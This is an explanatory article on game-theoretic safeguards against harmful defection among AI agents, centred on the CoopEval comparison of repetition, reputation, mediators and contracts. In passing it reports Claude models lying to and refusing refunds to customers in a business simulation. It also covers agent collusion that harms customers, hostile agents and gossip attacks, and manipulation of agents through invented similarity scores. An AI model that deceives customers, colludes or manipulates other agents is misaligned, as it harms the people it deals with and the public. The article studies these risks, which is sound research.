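# Safeguards against harmful defection among AI agents

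## Why AI agents defect and what a safeguard can change

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. Its deployer is the person or organisation it acts for. When agents of different deployers buy from one another, divide up work or use the same servers, their goals overlap only in part, and an agent can often do better for its own deployer by acting against the others' interests. For example, a seller that has already been paid can send poor goods, and a program on a shared server can take more than its share of the processing time. Both are examples of defection, a term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Defection is an action that benefits the agent taking it and leaves the others in the interaction worse off than cooperation would.

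A safeguard against defection is a rule, technical limit, contract or institution that changes the payoff from defecting, how visible defection is, or whether it is possible. How much a safeguard has to change depends on the payoffs, which are easiest to see in a single exchange between two agents.

### Two agents and one exchange

Suppose two small publishers each deploy an agent. One agent can translate and the other can illustrate, and they agree to swap work. Each starts with a budget worth 1 to its deployer. An agent that spends the budget on careful work produces something worth 2 to its partner. An agent that keeps the budget sends filler worth nothing. Neither sees the other's work until both have sent their own.

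| | Agent B cooperates | Agent B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Agent A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A lone defector ends with 3 because it keeps its own budget and also receives work worth 2, while its victim has spent its budget and received nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on cooperation among AI agents, uses the same four payoffs.

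If agent B cooperates, agent A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning one that is best for a party whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

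Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If A alone switches to careful work, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. A promise to cooperate, made before the exchange, does not change any of these payoffs.

The game is a type of social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (1980), a review by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, defines this as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting, whatever the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. A social dilemma can involve many parties. In the public goods game, a standard laboratory version, four players each hold 100 points and may put them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits evenly. Contributing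 100 points therefore returns 50 to each player, so the contributor loses 50 and the other three gain 50 each. Each player ends with 200 points if everyone contributes all their points and with 100 if nobody contributes.

Sometimes an agent defects only because it expects the other to. Tewolde and colleagues include a trust game in which an investor decides whether to hand over money and a recipient decides whether to share the returns. If the recipient shares, the investor gets 10 by investing and 6 by holding back. But the recipient earns more by keeping everything, and an investor who foresees this holds back. A safeguard would only need to bind the recipient, because the investor has no reason to defect on a partner who shares.

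### Who bears the cost

In the exchange of translations and illustrations, the victim is a trading partner that knows who cheated it and roughly what it lost. That knowledge affects the choice of safeguard. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of law enforcement, uses it to explain why contracts are mainly enforced privately. A right to sue makes use of the victim's information, so no authority has to pay to find it.

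Users of a shared resource are in a weaker position. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and cancels all but one later. Its user gains time to decide, but other diners find the restaurants full and cannot tell whose assistant is to blame. The paper also cites GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models, the text-generating systems that most current agents run on, fished a shared lake, grazed a shared pasture or managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 percent of cases. When one party begins to overuse a resource, others often respond by taking more, which speeds up the depletion.

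Interactions between AI agents can harm members of the public who took no part in them. Hammond and colleagues warn that assistants that constantly switch their users between products and services could set off a run on bank deposits. Each saver gains a slightly better rate, but a failing bank also hurts people who have neither an account there nor an agent. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a society may need public investigators when victims cannot easily find out who harmed them.

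Defection is harmful when it leaves partners, users of a shared resource or the public worse off overall, but not all defection does. The same table can describe the agents of two competing sellers that have agreed on a high price. Cooperating means keeping to that price, and defecting means undercutting it. If only one undercuts, it gains 1, its rival loses 2, and the sellers' joint profit falls from 4 to 3. The table leaves out the customers, who pay less and so gain what the sellers lose on existing sales. The lower price also lets some people buy who had stayed away before. A safeguard that made the agents keep their agreement would therefore protect a cartel at the customers' expense.

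Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into three kinds. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as cooperation between sellers in a market, which is efficient because sellers compete. To illustrate miscoordination, they trained one model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The example shows why penalties don't prevent miscoordination, since neither driver had anything to gain from blocking the road.

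Defection falls mostly under conflict, but the definition does not cover every case. Hammond and colleagues count an outcome as conflict if some other outcome would make one party better off and nobody worse off. Mutual defection, where each party gets 1, meets this definition. When only one party defects, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0. This outcome does not count as conflict because every alternative would leave the defector worse off, even though it is the outcome in which one party does the most damage to another.

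### The deterrence condition

Suppose that somebody penalises defectors. Let g be the gain from defecting, p the chance that a defector incurs the penalty, and S the size of the penalty. An agent that cares only about its average return will defect when g is greater than p times S. The penalty deters it when

pS ≥ g

In the table, g is 1 whichever way the partner moves, so if p is 0.25, S must be at least 4. Polinsky and Shavell trace this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to the economist Gary Becker, who formalized it in 1968.

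An agent can earn at most 3 in one exchange, so the proceeds cannot cover a penalty of 4. An enforcer that can seize only those proceeds would therefore have to catch at least one defector in three. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *law, public enforcement of*, note that the law likewise deters people too little when their wealth is smaller than the necessary fine. The problem is probably common with software agents, which usually own nothing beyond what their deployers provide. One remedy is a deposit of money or another asset, which the agent lodges beforehand and forfeits if it breaks its commitment. Another is to make the deployer pay. Polinsky and Shavell recommend that a firm pay whatever part of a fine its employee cannot, because the two together would escape that part if only the employee were liable.

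An enforcer can also base the penalty on the harm, h, instead of the gain. Polinsky and Shavell's formula for the best fine is h/p, because a party facing it will go ahead only when its gain exceeds the harm it causes. In the table, a defector's partner loses 2, so at a detection rate of 0.25 the formula gives 8, twice the minimum for deterrence. The larger penalty leaves a margin in case the enforcer has underestimated g.

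Enforcement mistakes weaken deterrence in two ways. An enforcer may let a defector off, which lowers the expected penalty for defecting. It may also penalise an agent that cooperated, and an agent that may be penalised anyway has less reason to cooperate. If the enforcer lets off a fraction a of the defectors it examines and penalises a fraction c of the cooperators it examines, the condition for deterrence becomes p(1 − a − c)S ≥ g. With both rates at one in ten, the smallest penalty that deters rises from 4 to 5. Wrongful penalties also drive useful participants away, which is an argument against making S enormous and rarely checking, even though that would save effort. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a party responds to the chance and the penalty it perceives, so an AI agent that has not taken in the rule will behave as if p were zero.

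### Four levers

A safeguard can change any of the three quantities in the condition by lowering the gain from defecting, raising the chance of detection or raising the penalty. It can also make the action unavailable, whatever those quantities are. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation when the law does it to people or firms, for instance by taking away a driving licence or a firm's right to operate in a market.

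| Lever | Institutional safeguard | Technical safeguard | Contractual safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the gain | A charge for heavy use | A queue that slows heavy users | A side payment from defector to victim |
| Raise the chance of detection | Audits, protection for whistleblowers | Activity logs, verified identities | A right to inspect the partner's records |
| Raise the penalty | Fines | Automatic suspension | A deposit |
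| Remove the action | Loss of a licence | A quota or access limit | Handing the decision to a mediator |

A side payment is a transfer between agents that depends on what each of them did. Suppose A and B agree that a lone defector pays its victim 1.5. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting back. Cooperation is now the dominant action, provided someone makes the defector pay. A mediator is a third party that announces a plan in advance and then decides for any agent that lets it. Only those agents lose the option to defect.

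The expected penalty for defecting is the chance of being identified multiplied by the size of the penalty, so neither deters an agent if the other is zero. Removing the action works even on an agent that misjudges or ignores the odds. However, a hard limit also blocks legitimate uses, such as a burst of heavy computing that other users would gladly have made room for.

The same measures can be used against cartels, except that one of them is used to encourage defection instead of discouraging it. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a list by Idowu and colleagues of the mechanisms that human societies use against collusion: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. Sanctions raise the penalty for collusion, and monitoring raises the chance of detecting it. Leniency encourages defection by giving a lighter penalty to a cartel member that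 reports the others, which benefits the public. Idowu and colleagues list distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

### Changing the agent or changing the situation

Every lever in the table changes the situation in which the agent acts and leaves its goals alone. The other approach is to change the agent itself, by instructing it to be considerate or training it on moral choices. Training does affect how agents behave. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic's Claude models lied and refused refunds in a business simulation. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to harden the models against hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model.

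But improvements made for other reasons can make models cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, with related models that answer directly. Their prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs in the table above, multiplied by 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials, while its reasoning counterpart, o1, cooperated in 16. With reasoning, the count fell from 96 to 3 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 100 to 0 for Alibaba's Qwen3, but only from 100 to 96 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning.

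Sibling models may differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado's test of GPT-4o alone is more informative. In the public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered at once and in 33 percent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Li and Shirado suggest, but did not test, that this happens because developers build and test reasoning on contests and exams, where success means beating others. They also always listed the cooperative option first, so any bias towards one position could have shifted the rates. Switching reasoning off would not solve the problem, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without it.

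In Li and Shirado's repeated games, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in groups that mixed the two models, at least in the early rounds, by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. Yet groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. Choosing which agent to deploy is therefore also a social dilemma. A deployer that picks whichever agent earns more in a mixed group will pick o1, but if all deployers do so, they will all earn less than if they had all picked GPT-4o.

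The operator of a platform where agents meet cannot count on participants to resolve that dilemma by restraint. Hammond and colleagues judge that modifying agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that in an open system, participants may not all receive the same moral instruction, and an instruction to give up payoff may not survive stronger pressure to perform. A deployer who installs a considerate agent among defectors gets the payoff of 0 in the table. The operator has more say over whom an agent deals with, what it can learn about them beforehand, and which agreements it can enter.

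## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared in one experiment

Game theorists have long known several ways to make cooperation worthwhile in a social dilemma. Partners can meet repeatedly, strangers can look up each other's records, a mediator can decide for both sides, or a contract can move money between them. Tewolde and colleagues compared all four in CoopEval, an experiment they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They kept the agents and games the same and changed only what they call the mechanism, the arrangement under which the agents play.

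### The agents and the games

The experiment used six model configurations: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and GPT-4o, the only older model. Every agent received the rules, the payoffs and an instruction to maximise its own points. The instructions left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels to keep agents from repeating textbook answers, but a Gemini agent still identified the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. Because language models are bad at choosing at random, an agent could mix its actions by stating a percentage for each, and the software made the draw.

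One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the exchange of translations and illustrations. In the trust game, the recipient got 10 points for sharing and 20 for keeping everything. In the public goods game, three players started with 1 point each, and the pot grew by half instead of doubling. Each player ended with 1.5 points if all contributed and 1 if nobody did.

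In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller who drops to 4 earns 6. The other then does best by dropping to 3, and the undercutting continues until both name 2.

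Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of mechanism, game and models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. To average over games with different payoffs, they rescaled the results so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation.

With no mechanism, the average score was 0.072. The recent models defected almost every time in all four games. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, in about half of its decisions, though it contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Its partners gained from this cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, every other model averaged more than 1 point, which is what each player gets when everyone defects, while GPT-4o averaged 0.72.

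### Repetition and reputation

Repetition gives an agent something to lose. Suppose that after each round A and B play again with probability δ, and that both cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If neither defects, A earns 2 in every round that takes place. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so A's expected total is

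2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

If A defects at once, it earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, because B retaliates:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

A does at least as well by cooperating if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and therefore

δ ≥ 1/2

CoopEval used a probability of 0.8, at which cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. In the deterrence condition, the gain g is 1, and p is 1 because the partner notices every defection. The penalty S is 4, the value of the cooperation that the defector loses in later rounds, and no outside enforcer has to impose it. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1/2 for the public goods game, 1/4 for the traveler's dilemma and 5/8 for the trust game, so 0.8 was high enough in all four games.

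The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in it. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier round. The agents in CoopEval saw only the three most recent rounds. That is enough to play grim trigger, because once both sides have begun to defect, those rounds always include a defection.

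Under the reputation mechanism, agents changed partners after every round but could see some of each new partner's past. If A cheats B, A's later partners can refuse to cooperate with A. The arithmetic is the same as for repetition, provided that later partners see the defection and respond to it, and that A cannot escape its record by returning under a new name.

With reputation, unlike repetition, an agent may see a defection without knowing what prompted it. Suppose A cheats B, C defects on A in response, and D later meets C and sees that C defected. If D punishes every defector, C suffers for having punished A, and agents will learn not to punish. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the standard solution in evolutionary game theory, justified punishment, under which an agent that defects on a partner in bad standing keeps its good reputation. D can apply this rule only if it knows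 what A did. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions of reputation. In one, agents saw a short record of their partner's recent rounds. In the other, the record also covered the recent rounds of the partner's earlier partners, and of those agents' partners in turn.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator can make cooperation safe in a single round. Before play, each agent in CoopEval proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for the players who delegated to it, depending on whether there were one or two of them (or up to three in the public goods game). The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random. Each agent could then delegate its move to the winning mediator or act for itself.

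In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for the delegating agent if only one does. Agent A then receives the following payoffs.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows show that delegating is never worse for A than defecting, whatever B does. If B chooses its own move, the mediator defects for A, so A gets the same payoff as if it had defected itself. If B also delegates, A gets 2 instead of 1.

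The plan would fail if the mediator also cooperated for an agent that delegated alone, because B could then act for itself, defect and take 3, leaving A with 0. In the two simpler games, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the mediators that agents proposed avoided such mistakes and made joint delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, mainly because GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2 proposed faulty mediators.

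Agents proposed and voted on contracts in the same way. A contract set a payment for each action and took effect only if every agent signed it. A well-designed contract could make cooperation the dominant action, as the side payment of 1.5 did in the earlier example. The software transferred the points automatically, so no agent could refuse to pay.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, such as mutual defection and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Under each mechanism, there are strategies that lead to the better outcome and that no player gains by abandoning alone. This holds at every stage of play, even after someone has deviated, so the strategies do not rely on threats that a player would rather not carry out.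 For repetition and reputation, the theorem also requires a high enough chance of another round.

Reputation has the full guarantee only if agents see the extended record and it goes back to the beginning. For the short record, and for any record that stops after a few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, in which the plan may include punishments that an agent would prefer to skip when the time came. The records in the experiment covered three rounds, so the reputation mechanism tested there had only this weaker guarantee.

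Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. An agent whose partner will defect in every round can do no better than to defect too. In the mediator's table, if B defects, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so A has no reason to delegate. An agent also gains nothing by signing a contract that its partner will reject. The theorem therefore shows that agents could cooperate under each mechanism, but not whether they will.

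### How much the agents cooperated

The four mechanisms produced very different results, even though the theorem covers them all. The last column of the table gives the average scores that Tewolde and colleagues report. The other columns show their average payoffs in each game, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
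|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts lead on average, but almost all of their advantage over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the other three games the two mechanisms are within 0.05 of each other, and mediation is slightly ahead in the trust game. This is probably because the public goods game has three players. A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates is useless if one player stays out, and GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate. Contracts also needed everyone's consent, but agents signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated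 to the winning mediator.

The strength of the incentive does not explain where repetition worked. Repetition scored only 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma, which has the lowest threshold (1/4), but 0.89 in the trust game, which has the highest (5/8). The agents' first moves probably mattered more. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, which gave their partners a reason to defect in return.

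A deployer may lose from a mechanism that raises the group's total. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude ended with 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have had with no contract and no contributions. Qwen ended with 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation yields. These figures varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also remark that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

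The agents that cooperated mostly did so because they had worked out that it was in their own interest, not out of altruism. These mechanisms are meant to work that way. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions, excluding the Gemini version that answered without reasoning. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons were the agent's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium.

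### Selection among models

The average scores come from a population in which all six models are equally common. In practice, deployers would probably switch to whichever model earned them more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switching with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which successful types become more common.

The simulation used the payoffs that each model had earned against every other, and it began with each model making up one sixth of an imaginary population. At each of its 1,000 steps, it calculated what each model would earn on average against the current population, multiplied the model's share by e raised to the power of 0.1 times those earnings, and then rescaled all the shares to add up to 1. If one model earns 0.2 points more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 2 percent in one step, and about sevenfold over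 a hundred steps if the gap stays the same.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated, and the score fell to nearly zero. With a mechanism, selection favoured models that cooperated with one another and penalised those that used the mechanism badly. Li and Shirado's results suggested that choosing a model is a social dilemma for deployers. Repetition, mediation or contracts largely remove this dilemma, because the models that are good for the group then also earn more for their own deployers. The result is most notable for repetition, which needs neither a trusted third party nor anyone to enforce payments.

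The six models did not learn during the simulation. Only their shares of the population changed, so the near-perfect scores come from populations in which the weakest players had almost vanished. Under mediation, GPT-4o would have scored only 0.251 against the final population. An operator that has to admit every agent cannot count on weak players disappearing, and its results may stay closer to those with equal shares. The simulation also had no newcomers, so it could not show whether a skilled exploiter would spread through a cooperative population. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because each agent there meets a changing mix of partners and the experiment yields no separate payoff for each pair of models.

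### Why reputation did badly

In the traveler's dilemma, agents with access to reputations scored slightly lower than agents with no mechanism. Their written reasoning suggests that they did not know how to interpret the records. With reputations available, 58 percent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time.

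Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate. To use a record of past rounds, an agent must guess why a partner defected, predict what the partner will do next, and work out how others will interpret the agent's own response.

The extended record gives agents more information and is the one the theorem favours, yet it led to less cooperation than the short record. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the records in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents earned an average of 1.54 points when the extended record covered two rounds, 1.36 when it covered three and 1.41 when it covered four. Raising the chance of another round should have encouraged cooperation, but with the short record, average earnings fell from 1.54 at a chance of 0.7 to 1.32 at 0.9. Each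 average comes from only three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

A larger experiment confirms that long histories can reduce cooperation, even when partners stay the same. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had seven openly available models play four repeated dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown the last two rounds, but in 21 percent when shown the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more regardless of history length.

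To test whether the amount of text was the problem, Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the past defections in the record had caused the decline. One accidental defection can provoke retaliation, and a long record keeps both in view for many rounds. CoopEval tested histories of two to four rounds, and within that range the length made little difference to how well repetition worked. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that repetition might work much less well among agents that keep complete logs.

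The agents in CoopEval also had no common rule for judging a past defection. One agent might see it as cheating and another as deserved punishment, and an agent could not tell which view its next partner would take. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of reputation that supplies such judgements. In one of its games, an agent (the donor) could give up some of its own payoff to give its partner a larger benefit, and no two agents ever met twice. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, so other agents learned both what the donor had done and what the recipient thought of it. Four reasoning models never cooperated without these messages but did so in 69 to 100 percent of rounds when the messages were available.

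Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, cooperation dropped sharply. When they knew that 1 meant good and 0 meant bad, cooperation improved, but several models still did worse than with full messages. This supports the view that CoopEval's agents lacked a shared norm. But the games and most of the models were different, so the percentages can't be used to rank gossip among CoopEval's mechanisms. Tewolde accepts that reputation's low scores in CoopEval may partly reflect agents having no way to agree on a norm, and does not generalize from them to reputation as a whole.

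### Telling agents how similar they are

Two agents that run on the same model may well make the same choice. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied how agents with partial information about each other could use this to cooperate in a single round. Suppose A believes that B will copy A's choice with probability b and will otherwise defect. If A cooperates, its expected payoff is 2b. If A defects, B defects whether or not it is copying A, and A gets 1. A therefore expects more from cooperating when b is above 1/2.

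Causal decision theory rejects this reasoning. It holds that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and A's choice does not cause B's, so A should defect however similar the two are. Evidential decision theory lets A treat its choice as evidence of what B will do, which can justify cooperating. Because a similarity score does not change the payoffs, it works only on agents that reason this way.

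Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 percent, in 70 percent of decisions, and not at all at the highest scores.

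In a second experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from one of ten tests, two of which consisted of die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even in response to these random scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored them, although they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected as before. In the first experiment, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 had also cooperated when they learned that a score existed but was unavailable.

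Kundu and colleagues next computed real similarity scores for the same five models, using four of the tests. When they measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, the best scores recovered about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores from a test of very hard academic questions recovered almost none, because the models often gave different answers. When models instead judged their own similarity from a partner's answers and explanations, they rated each other as highly similar even on the hard questions, and cooperated accordingly. This raised the group's average earnings, but GPT-5.4 mini always defects, so a model that overrates its similarity to GPT-5.4 mini will cooperate with it and get 0.

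Kundu and colleagues place the best externally computed scores just above mediation in the CoopEval ranking. That comparison is too favourable, because the 72 percent comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, while the mediation score of 0.695 is an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracts 0.84, although with different models. Similarity also did little for cooperation in the public goods game, which has more than two players. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate agents with invented scores, and advise against using unverifiable ones.

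### How far the results carry

Three runs per combination are too few to show much about how one pair of models plays one game. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on totals over many combinations. With only four games, even the totals depend heavily on which games were included. The standard error of the repetition score, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.141, mainly because repetition did much better in two games than in the other two. The gap between contracts and reputation is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty. The ranking of contracts relative to mediation is less certain because it depends on a single game.

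The games in CoopEval also leave out many difficulties of real dealings. Agents never have to check the quality of what they received, the records are true, the mediator does exactly what it announced, and nobody can avoid a payment. Mediation and contracts are therefore enforced perfectly and at no cost, so their scores are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Repetition relies less on outside enforcement because partners punish defectors themselves, but they still have to notice the defection.

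*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar mechanisms in a more complex setting. Its simulated market had 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and told to care only about their own total. Each agent could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, but it gained only by consuming the other two, at 3 per unit, so it had to trade. A trading partner could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions, including free communication alone, reputation scores, contracts and mediation. Over those rounds, the researchers introduced up to 16 disruptive agents that followed fixed rules.

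Mediation held up best. Agents in this market could delegate a trade to a mediator, which either carried it out so that both sides delivered or cancelled it. Contracts ranked first in CoopEval, but both experiments found that mediation worked well among self-interested agents. Ng and Shen's agents all ran on the same model, so the experiment does not show how mediation would work in this market among models of mixed ability, a setting in which mediation was weak in CoopEval.

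CoopEval also had no agents built to exploit the others. All six models were general-purpose systems that tried to earn points, and some were not very good at it. Ng and Shen wrote instructions for hostile agents and improved them over six versions. The most effective version reduced the honest agents' earnings by 13.3 percent, but the market did not collapse. Ng and Shen attacked only the mediated market, so it is unclear whether contracts would have held up better or worse. Zhu and colleagues tested gossip against two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the public messages with their own experience.

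The scores also count only the players' own payoffs. This matters most in the traveler's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues present as a game between two sellers. A score of 1 means that both sellers charge the highest price, and the game leaves out the customers who pay it, so a contract that helps sellers fix prices counts as a success. Contracts scored 0.71 in this game, higher than any other mechanism, so a platform that offered them without restriction might help cartels as much as honest partners.

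Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk and urge caution in applying their results. In a later account of the project, Tewolde also accepts most of the other objections and describes the ranking as a starting point. The experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and the success of mediators and contracts may depend on how agents proposed and voted for them. Researchers are now studying whether cooperation survives among stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation, whether a mechanism can support useful cooperation without also helping agents collude, and how mechanisms perform when agents are deceptive.

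Tewolde also proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, modelled on the cards AI companies publish to describe a model's purpose, testing and limitations. A card would list the mechanism's requirements and formal guarantees, the exact version tested, its performance and any safety failures observed. For CoopEval's mediation, the requirements would include a third party that every agent trusts to carry out its announced plan, and the results would include the drop to 0.47 in the three-player game. An operator could then see that a mediator might suit exchanges between two agents but needs more testing before it manages a resource that many agents share.

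## Contracts with payments between agents

Contracts had the highest average score in CoopEval, 0.801, but its software monitored every action and collected every payment. In a real market, somebody has to draft the terms, persuade the other side to accept them, prove a breach and find the money to pay for it. Much of the theory behind such contracts predates language-model agents and comes from economics and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

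### How a payment changes the game

Suppose the agents that swap translations for illustrations sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim t. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when t is greater than 1. With t = 2, the payoffs become:

| | Agent B cooperates | Agent B defects |
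|---|---|---|
| **Agent A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 1 |
| **Agent A defects** | A gets 1, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever B does. No money changes hands when both cooperate, so a contract that works requires only the effort of agreeing on it.

Payments can also support help that benefits only one side. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which one player earns 0 by helping and 1 by not helping, while its help is worth 10 to the other player. The first player would not delegate to a mediator that chose to help, because it would end up worse off. If the other player pays 5 for the help, each ends up with 5.

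### Contracts between learning agents

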